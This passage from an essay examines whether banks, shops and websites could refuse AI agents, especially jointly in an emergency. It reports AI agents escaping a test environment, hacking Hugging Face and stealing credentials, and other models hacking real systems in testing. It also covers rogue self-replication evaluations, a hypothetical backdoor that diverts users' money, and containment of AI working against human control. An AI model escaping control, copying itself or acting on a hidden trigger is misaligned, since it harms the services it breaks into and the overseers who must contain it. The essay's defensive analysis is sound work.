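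They wouldn't have switched it off, though. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system that works against human control from neutralising it. If the authorities relax containment too early, they could have to start again, because the system may have left dormant copies on other devices. The same applies to refusal. Services can readmit the bookkeeping start-up once it has fixed its software, but they would have to keep refusing an agent of this kind until somebody found the machines it ran on.

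### Could a service refuse one family of models?

If researchers discovered that a hidden command made a popular family of open-weight models send users' money elsewhere, services might want to refuse every agent that runs on those models, whoever operates it. Lugoloobi and colleagues expect some websites to refuse particular models for legal, commercial or cost reasons. Their study, in which they ran nine of 14 models from downloaded weights, gives some idea of how well such refusals would work.

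When the models were grouped into families, the detector's average F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 depending on the task, slightly better than for individual models. Open weights didn't make a model harder to identify. The detector scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, and between 0.64 and 0.74 on Claude. But even a score of 0.8 leaves many mistakes. If precision and recall were both 0.8, one in five sessions that a site refused would come from another family, and one in five sessions from the unwanted family would get in.

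People who run open-weight models also control more of the setup, which can change how the model behaves on a page. When the researchers ran three open-weight models on two programs for serving models, a detector trained on sessions from one program still scored 0.83 or 0.84 on sessions from the other, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told four open-weight models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, the detector's score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, but it rose to 0.96 after training on sessions with the new instructions.

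A large shop could probably keep up with the combinations it knows about. Retraining the detector on all 14 models took about three seconds. Collecting the sessions for the whole study took about three days, and access to models through other companies' interfaces cost $2,890. But changing the agent software makes the detector no better than chance until it has new examples, and anyone who wants to avoid a ban can make that change.

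The detector was also unreliable with models it hadn't been trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of training, then measured how often the detector rated a session from that model as less familiar than a session from one of the others. On this measure, called AUROC, guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task. But ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when it was included in training, scored as low as 0.38. In that case, the detector usually rated its sessions as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on.

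Many people train open-weight models further, compress them to fit a smaller machine or merge them with other models. Lugoloobi and colleagues never compared a modified model with its original. They tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an older Qwen model with extra training in operating software, but didn't test the older model itself. UI-TARS was easy to recognise, with scores between 0.79 and 0.93, so a model can still have a recognisable fingerprint after extra training. That fingerprint may well differ from the original model's, in which case a ban on the original would miss the modified version.

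Better methods can match a modified model with its original, but they need more access than a website normally has. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test that gives a model specially chosen text and compares its answers with the original's. Without access to the models' inner workings, the test matched 94% of the further-trained versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B and 88% of those of Mistral-7B. It also matched most compressed versions and produced almost no false matches.

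*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares patterns inside models when they refuse harmful requests. The researchers tested seven original models and 76 derived ones. This fingerprint survived compression, further training and merging, but was much weaker after pruning, which removes parts of a model, and distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one.

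A website can't inspect its visitors' models. It could hide test questions in a page, but an agent might ignore them or never send the answers back. The method would also look uncomfortably like the hidden instructions criminals use to hijack agents. For now, recognising a model family from its behaviour might help a service decide which sessions to check more closely in the days after a discovery. The technique isn't accurate enough to justify closing customers' accounts, and it won't stop an operator who is trying to hide.

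### Can agents get accounts and computers by themselves?

An agent without an operator has to find computers to run on and keep replacing the accounts it loses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed this scenario, which it called "rogue replication", in 2024. It found no decisive barrier to AI agents earning money, acquiring computing power and multiplying. It still gave the scenario a lower priority because it wasn't clear that rogue agents would add much to the number of bad actors already using AI agents.

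Since then, researchers have tested many of the individual steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on the other replication tasks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites an evaluation in which models could set up machines at cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves. They couldn't complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity verification. This suggests that customer checks come at a useful point in the process, although the evaluation doesn't show what happens when a human accomplice passes the check for the agent.

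Those results are already old. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. No model in those tests tried to copy itself without prompting, but the paper warned that even people with few resources might soon be able to release agents that copy themselves. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) concluded that agents couldn't yet replicate entirely on their own with publicly available techniques, though it relied on the institute's work from the previous year.

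Identity checks also matter less if an agent can break into computers instead of renting them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They got into its systems without passing a customer check. OpenAI controlled the model behind those agents, but if somebody published the weights of an equally capable model, no developer could stop every copy.

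Money may be a more lasting constraint. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that earns an income, pays for its own computers and copies itself from one cloud company to another. The paper notes that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools. An agent with an income would need somewhere to keep it, and a bank would ask for a customer's identity.

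Other payment methods require less identification. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access, with identification optional. These wallets may be enough for a newspaper that wants a few cents for an article, but they are less useful to a service that may later need to know whom to refuse.

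### Identifiers, customer checks and proof of humanity

A service that can't recognise agents could ask its visitors to prove something about themselves. The main proposals differ in what visitors would have to prove, but each would reduce visitors' privacy.

| Proposal | What the service learns | What it still doesn't know | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent is visiting and who is responsible for it | Whether the agent will behave well | Records link the agent's actions to a person |
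| Customer check | Who opened the account | Who or what uses it afterwards | More companies handle identity documents |
| Proof of humanity | That a real person holds the credential | Whether that person is present | Everyone must satisfy an issuer that they are a real person |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, even if the copy exists only for a single chat. Anyone dealing with that copy could look up information about it, such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down.

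*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which Chan co-wrote, builds on the OAuth standard for access tokens. The agent would carry three credentials: one for the person it acts for, one for the agent itself, and one that sets out what the person has allowed it to do. The bank could check that the workshop owner had permitted payments of up to £500 and refuse a larger one. If something went wrong, the bank would know whose permission to cancel.

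These credentials would work just as well for open-weight models, because they don't have to come from the model's developer. But an operator who wants to hide won't use them. A site may also know exactly who is requesting access and still not know whether to grant it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes this point about the whole effort to give agents identities.

Using the same identifier everywhere weakens privacy, because a pharmacy, a newspaper and a bank could combine their records and learn a great deal about the person behind the agent. An agent could use a different identifier for each service, but then a service couldn't tell whether others had banned that agent.

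Barnett and colleagues want cloud companies and work platforms to check their customers strictly. These checks make accounts more expensive for an agent that nobody answers for, but they don't stop the workshop owner's local agent, because the owner passes them honestly. Each extra company that collects passport scans gives thieves another place to steal them from, and some people don't have the documents.

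Proof of humanity is meant to avoid most of that disclosure. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer would give each person only one, and services couldn't link a person's uses of it across sites. If a service allowed one account per credential, an agent opening ten accounts there a day would need credentials from ten new people each day.

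However, the credential would prove only that a human obtained it, not that a human is using it now. The workshop owner could let an agent use it, and someone short of money could sell theirs. The issuer would also have great power over people's access to services, and websites that had never needed to know whether a reader was human might start asking.

Cloudflare doubts that its system of trust will work for people who need to stay anonymous, so it suggests that companies explore measures such as private rate limiting, which limits each visitor's activity without revealing who they are. This would suit open-weight agents because it wouldn't depend on the model or the operator. It would slow down an agent that opens thousands of accounts but hardly affect one that pays a timber bill.

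### Why only an allowlist reaches unlabelled agents

An unlabeled agent that looks like a person gets past any blocklist. It also gets past an allowlist of approved agents, because the service can turn away an unlisted agent only if it knows the visitor is an agent.

To close the gap, the allowlist has to cover people as well. Every visitor must show a credential, log in to a known account or use a registered device. The service refuses anyone who can't, so it no longer has to work out which visitors are agents.

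Banks already do something like this, since nobody can make a payment without an account. An ordinary website would lose much more by doing it, because some automated visitors are useful to it. Cloudflare's directory includes bots that fetch podcasts, create link previews in messaging apps, check pages for accessibility and warn owners when a site is down. The website's owner would have to approve each of these bots or do without it.

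The allowlist would also shut out people who use a library computer, lack a recent phone or have no identity papers. Others could get a credential but have good reasons not to show one, for example when they look up an illness or a divorce lawyer. A hobbyist with a harmless open-weight agent would have to find a company willing to vouch for it.

Even then, the workshop owner's local agent would get in, because it uses the credentials of someone on the list. An allowlist works best against agents that have no cooperating person behind them and can't steal or buy credentials.

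A service can avoid much of this drawback by applying the allowlist only to particular actions. The timber supplier could leave its catalogue open to everyone, accept credit orders only from established customers, and phone the customer whenever an order has a new delivery address. A stranger's agent could then read the prices, whatever model it ran on, but it couldn't have timber delivered on credit to an address that no established customer had confirmed.

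## Could many services refuse agents at once in an emergency?

An agent that one timber supplier turns away can try another. This hardly matters if the supplier only wanted to avoid a bad debt, but it is a serious problem if the agent is dangerous to everyone it deals with.

Take the hidden command that makes a popular family of open-weight models send users' money elsewhere. Suppose researchers discover it on a Saturday evening, when criminals are already setting it off with a certain phrase on web pages. Since the developer can't recall the models, the quickest way to limit the theft might be for banks, shops and business platforms to refuse the agents together until operators have replaced the models. To do that, they would need:

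1. a trigger, meaning evidence that they have agreed in advance is strong enough to act on
2. somebody entitled to decide that the evidence is there and to tell services to act
3. a channel that reaches thousands of services quickly and that outsiders can't use to send false alarms
4. a shared description of what to refuse, which a bank's systems and a shop's systems can both apply
5. a way back, including who decides when agents may return

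### Who could give the order?

Every service can already refuse agents on its own systems, but people don't always use their power to stop something. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice and not just a matter of having a button.

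A bank has an extra reason to hesitate, because refusing agents when its competitors still accept them would annoy its customers. An announcement from a body that all the banks trusted would help them act together, even if it had no legal force.

Perez looked for legal powers to stop AI systems in 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, and a Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Both provisions seem aimed at the AI system itself, so they would be of little use against copies that hundreds of operators run separately.

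According to Perez, the United States has no federal regime for stopping AI, though a member of Congress introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. State AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. Judging by this survey, no AI law lets anyone direct banks, marketplaces and email providers to refuse agents together.

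A government might use a more general power instead, as the US government did in June 2026. Citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

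That order went to a single company, which controlled every copy of the models. An order to refuse agents would have to reach thousands of services, most of which have no dealings with AI regulators. Anthropic stopped far more people than its order named because it couldn't tell them apart, and services could have the same problem. If a government told them to refuse agents built on one family of models, most couldn't see which model a visitor used and would have to refuse every agent or do nothing.

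### What emergency plans leave out

Researchers who plan for AI emergencies mostly focus on measures other than refusal by services. The main catalogue by Barnett and colleagues contains 35 measures for halting dangerous AI activities, from tracking chips to inspecting data centres, and services carry out none of them. Refusal comes up only in the appendix, as part of a proposal to deny a rogue AI money, work and rented computers.

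Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Accounts and payments are not among them. He also lists an analysis by the research organisation RAND of global options for stopping such a system, which include shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere. Blocking AI agents from online banking for a weekend would be much milder than either, so it is surprising that most plans leave it out.

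Gruetzemacher's framework suggests how joint refusal might work. He separates accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic measures that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Against a hostile system, he recommends deliberate escalation, with authorised steps that stay in place until somebody verifies that the threat is gone.

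A circuit-breaker would suit the hidden-phrase theft because the agents aren't trying to escape and the theft ends when they can no longer pay. A hostile system would be much harder to stop because it could open accounts before the alarm, pose as a person afterwards and wait for services to lift their restrictions.

Services do have some of what they would need:

| Requirement | What services have | What they would still need |
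|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Their own alarms | An agreed standard of evidence |
| Authority | Power over their own systems | A body that may direct or advise all of them |
| Channel | Cloudflare's network for websites, blocklists for email | An agreed emergency channel across industries |
| Description | The signatures and registrations of agents that identify themselves | A reliable way to describe the others |
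| Way back | Their own appeals and reviews | A common rule for readmission |

To fill some of these gaps, Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at every point where that is possible, and an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure layer. He would also give authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to justify a stop. A power over infrastructure would be attractive because one order to a company like Cloudflare could affect millions of websites. But somebody who could forge the order, or a government that wanted to suppress a particular tool, could use the same power to cut off a large part of the web's users.

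Legal authority alone might achieve little. Perez also had two language models sort reports of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly technical for agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms. The exact shares may be inaccurate because language models did the sorting. Still, the result for agents fits the detection studies, since a service can't obey an order to refuse agents it doesn't recognise.

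### How many services have to refuse?

Even with an order and a channel, some services would miss the message, doubt it or fail to recognise the agents. If an agent can use any of *n* similar services, and each refuses it with probability *p* regardless of what the others do, the probability that all of them refuse is:

P = pⁿ

If ten email providers would each refuse the agent nine times out of ten, P is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The agent would therefore find a provider that accepts it about two times in three.

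An agent may depend on several kinds of service, which helps the people trying to stop it. Suppose it needs a mailbox, a payment account and rented computers, can choose among ten providers of each, and must give up if it loses any one of these. Each kind of service stays open with a probability of 1 − 0.349, or 0.651. The agent can continue only if all three stay open, so the probability of stopping it is:

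1 − 0.651³ ≈ 0.72

| Similar services | Chance that each refuses | Chance that all refuse | Chance of stopping an agent that needs three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The benefit of better detection disappears quickly as more services are added. With 50 services, each would have to refuse the agent 99.8% of the time to give a 90% chance that all of them do. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because an agent may have saved money or opened spare mailboxes before the alarm. It may also replace what it loses, for example by using hacked computers instead of rented ones.

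The formula is valid only if services succeed or fail independently, which they don't if they share a network provider. Suppose all ten services rely on the same company to recognise agents, and it recognises this one with probability 0.9. All ten then refuse together with probability 0.9, far better than the 0.35 for independent services. But all ten let the agent in with probability 0.1, compared with one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if they worked independently. If five of the services share a provider and five work separately, the probability that all refuse is 0.9 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.53.

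A shared provider therefore makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. It can also spread a false alarm as fast as a true one, much as the faulty file spread during Cloudflare's outage in November 2025. Cloudflare has since finished a long engineering programme to make its configuration changes safer. This should help with accidents, but it would help less if the company carried out a mistaken order.

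If nine services each refuse agents with probability 0.99 and a tenth never refuses, the probability that all ten refuse is zero. The tenth may be a careless company, a criminal one, or an honest one in a country whose government doesn't accept that there is an emergency. This is one reason Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential for systems that operate across borders.

If one service keeps accepting agents after the others refuse them, the others can sometimes isolate it. If a mailbox company keeps serving dangerous agents, recipients' email providers can use blocklists to reject all its mail. Banks could likewise hold transfers from a payment company that has no controls. This also hurts the company's honest customers, but it means the refusal can work without that company's cooperation if the agents need it to reach the other services.

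Partial refusal can also be useful. The formula applies to an agent that can switch from one service to another, but in the hidden-phrase emergency the agents belong to honest people, most of whom won't open an account at another bank over the weekend. Each bank that refuses therefore protects its own customers. If banks with 90% of the customers refuse, roughly 90% of the customers are safe, even though the chance that every bank refuses may be tiny. This makes joint refusal much more promising against faulty agents than against hostile ones.

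### What Hugging Face noticed and revoked

In an emergency in July 2026, Hugging Face had to stop agents that had broken into its systems, and it did so alone. The agents came from a test at OpenAI, and Perez puts their number at about 700. Hugging Face knew none of this at the time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system running on an unknown model, which might have been a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

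The company's detection system uses language models to pick out the serious warnings from its security software. According to the disclosure, a combination of these warnings exposed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the fuller report that appeared on 27 July, reports that several layers of security software raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the warnings late.

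The agents' recorded activity lasted about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, ending after the security team had cut off network access. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* puts the activity at roughly two and a half days within the same dates. Either was long enough for the agents to carry out about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

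By the time it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and access tokens, rebuilt the compromised machines and fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. It had also begun to replace other credentials as a precaution, and it advised its users to replace theirs. The disclosure doesn't give the exact time of the revocations, but they came at most a week after the first action. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

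The agents could have done more damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one.

OpenAI found out last. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the order of events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference:

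| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learns that it already has |

OpenAI realised only in that last exchange that the two attacks were the same incident. Hugging Face had acted at least four days before OpenAI could have told it what to revoke. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. Nobody could have done that with an open-weight model, but all of Hugging Face's measures would still have worked against one.

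This is good evidence that a service can stop an agent without knowing its model, operator or purpose, but weaker evidence that many services could refuse agents at once. Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials and repaired its own machines, as any company does after a break-in, and it didn't have to turn away customers. It also took days to notice, although it is an AI company with its own security team. It warned the public three days after the agents' last action, too late for other services to use the warning during the attack.

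Hugging Face also had trouble using AI models to analyze the record of the attack. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An emergency order requiring every service to refuse open-weight models might have taken this tool away from the defenders as well. An emergency rule therefore needs an exception for the people responding to the emergency, which they need to arrange beforehand.

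Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures came from the companies that ran the tests, which can describe what their models did but are poorly placed to know what the affected companies noticed, which access they revoked and how long they took. Anyone planning a joint refusal would need those facts most. Hugging Face's account is valuable partly because Hugging Face was the target and gave times that others can compare with OpenAI's.

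### What would it cost to refuse every agent?

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare announced on 3 June 2026 that bot traffic had passed human traffic online, which he had not expected until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* reports that 57.5% of requests were automated and 42.5% were human. A service with that mix of traffic would refuse more requests than it answered if it blocked all automation.

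The figure covers requests for web pages across roughly a fifth of all websites, according to WorkOS's *AI agents now make up the majority of web traffic* (2026). Despite that title, the figure counts every kind of automated request, including those from search engines and from tools that check whether a site is working. Galilee and colleagues found that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since the last visit, which a site could refuse for a day without anyone noticing.

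The number of people who rely on agents is therefore a better measure of the disruption than the number of requests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, about a month and a half after its launch. Many of them may have tried it only once or use it only to look things up. But if even one in a hundred had a payment or booking under way on a given day, a general refusal would interrupt more than 100,000 payments or bookings for Muse users alone.

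Businesses would have more to lose. If suppliers and banks refused the bookkeeping start-up's agent from Saturday evening until Tuesday, the workshop owner could still pay the timber bill by hand. A larger firm that had handed its ordering to agents might have nobody left who knew which supplier to call. The harm from refusal depends heavily on whether firms keep a way to work without agents. Gruetzemacher makes a related point about harsher measures, that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. A firm that practises paying its bills by hand once a year makes it easier for everyone to refuse agents in an emergency.

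Cloudflare doubts that blanket blocking will keep working. In the past, a website could refuse visitors who came through an intermediary, such as a VPN, and ask them to switch it off. According to the position paper Rijo quotes, this "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic", because the site would be turning away most of its customers.

This seems right for ordinary business, even though Cloudflare has an interest in selling more refined controls. It is less convincing for an emergency, because businesses can stop serving customers for short periods. Shops close every night, and a bank can suspend online payments for a few hours of maintenance without losing its customers. The objection grows stronger the longer a refusal lasts and the more often false alarms cause one.

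### Refusing payments but allowing reading

Services could reduce the disruption by refusing only the actions that do the damage. In the hidden-phrase emergency, agents could still read prices, invoices and account balances, but banks would hold payments made by agents. The workshop's agent would find the timber bill and tell the owner the amount, and the owner would pay the bill.

Services could agree on a few levels in advance, so that an alarm needed to name only a level and an end date. One possible scale looks like this:

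| Level | What services refuse | What happens to the timber bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New accounts and payments to new payees, unless a person confirms them | The agent pays it as usual, because the supplier is an old payee |
| 2 | All agents' payments and orders, unless a person confirms them | The agent prepares the payment, and the owner approves it by phone |
| 3 | Everything agents do inside accounts | The owner finds and pays the bill by hand |
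| 4 | All visits from agents, including to public pages | The same, and the agent can't compare timber prices either |

Another advantage of Levels 1 and 2 is that services can apply them to everyone, without having to identify agents. If a bank asks every customer to confirm every payment by fingerprint, the rule covers unlabelled agents too. A weekend of this would irritate people, but they could still pay. Gruetzemacher's mildest circuit-breakers include checkpoints at which a human must approve an action. The confirmation request has to reach a person, though, not an agent that reads the owner's messages.

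Milder measures also let services act on weaker evidence. Suppose *q* is the probability that an alarm is real, *D* the damage if nobody acts, *s* the share of that damage which refusal would prevent, and *C* the cost of refusing. Refusal is worthwhile on average if:

q × s × D > C

Suppose an emergency would cause $1 billion of damage. Refusing all agents would prevent 80% of the damage but cost $300 million, so it is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 38% likely to be real. Holding agents' payments would prevent 60% but cost only $30 million, so it is worthwhile if that likelihood is at least 5%. With a few worrying reports and no confirmation, services could reasonably hold payments and wait for better evidence before refusing all agents.

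A rule that allows reading but refuses transactions would stop only some kinds of harm. It would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, which copied internal data and credentials and took no payments. It also would not stop an agent that searches public websites for weaknesses to attack. To stop such agents, a service would have to limit what visitors can read and how fast. Galilee and colleagues mention a nonprofit data provider that may want to block "bots or humans who exceed their rate limits". A rate limit depends on how a visitor behaves, so the service doesn't need to identify agents to apply it.

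Many services couldn't introduce these levels right away. A bank can already ask for extra confirmation, and a business platform can issue read-only tokens, but Cloudflare's simple settings have no switch for purchases. The owner of a small shop would have to write and test their own rule before the emergency.

### Letting agents back in

Somebody would also have to end the refusal. With the hidden phrase, services could readmit an operator's agent once the operator had replaced the model and said so in a signed message. They would have to trust the operator, because a website can't check which model is running. If the claim was false, the signature would at least identify the operator that made it.

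The decision would be harder after an attack by a hostile system, since a lack of activity could mean that the system is gone or that it is waiting. Investigators would need evidence from many services to tell the difference. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack on it because it had more than 17,000 recorded events. Deleting suspicious accounts would destroy that kind of evidence, so an emergency plan should have services freeze them and keep their records.

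Readmitting every agent at once could also cause trouble, because after three days they would return with a backlog of unpaid bills and unfinished orders. Services could lift the restrictions one level at a time, allowing reading first, then payments to existing payees, then payments to new ones. Anthropic also restored access to its two models in stages, and Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of reopening.

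An expiry date would guard against a refusal that nobody remembers to end or that some services prefer to keep. If the order lapsed after 72 hours unless somebody renewed it with reasons, a false alarm would do limited harm. A dominant platform that kept rival agents out afterwards could no longer cite the emergency as its reason if a competition authority asked.
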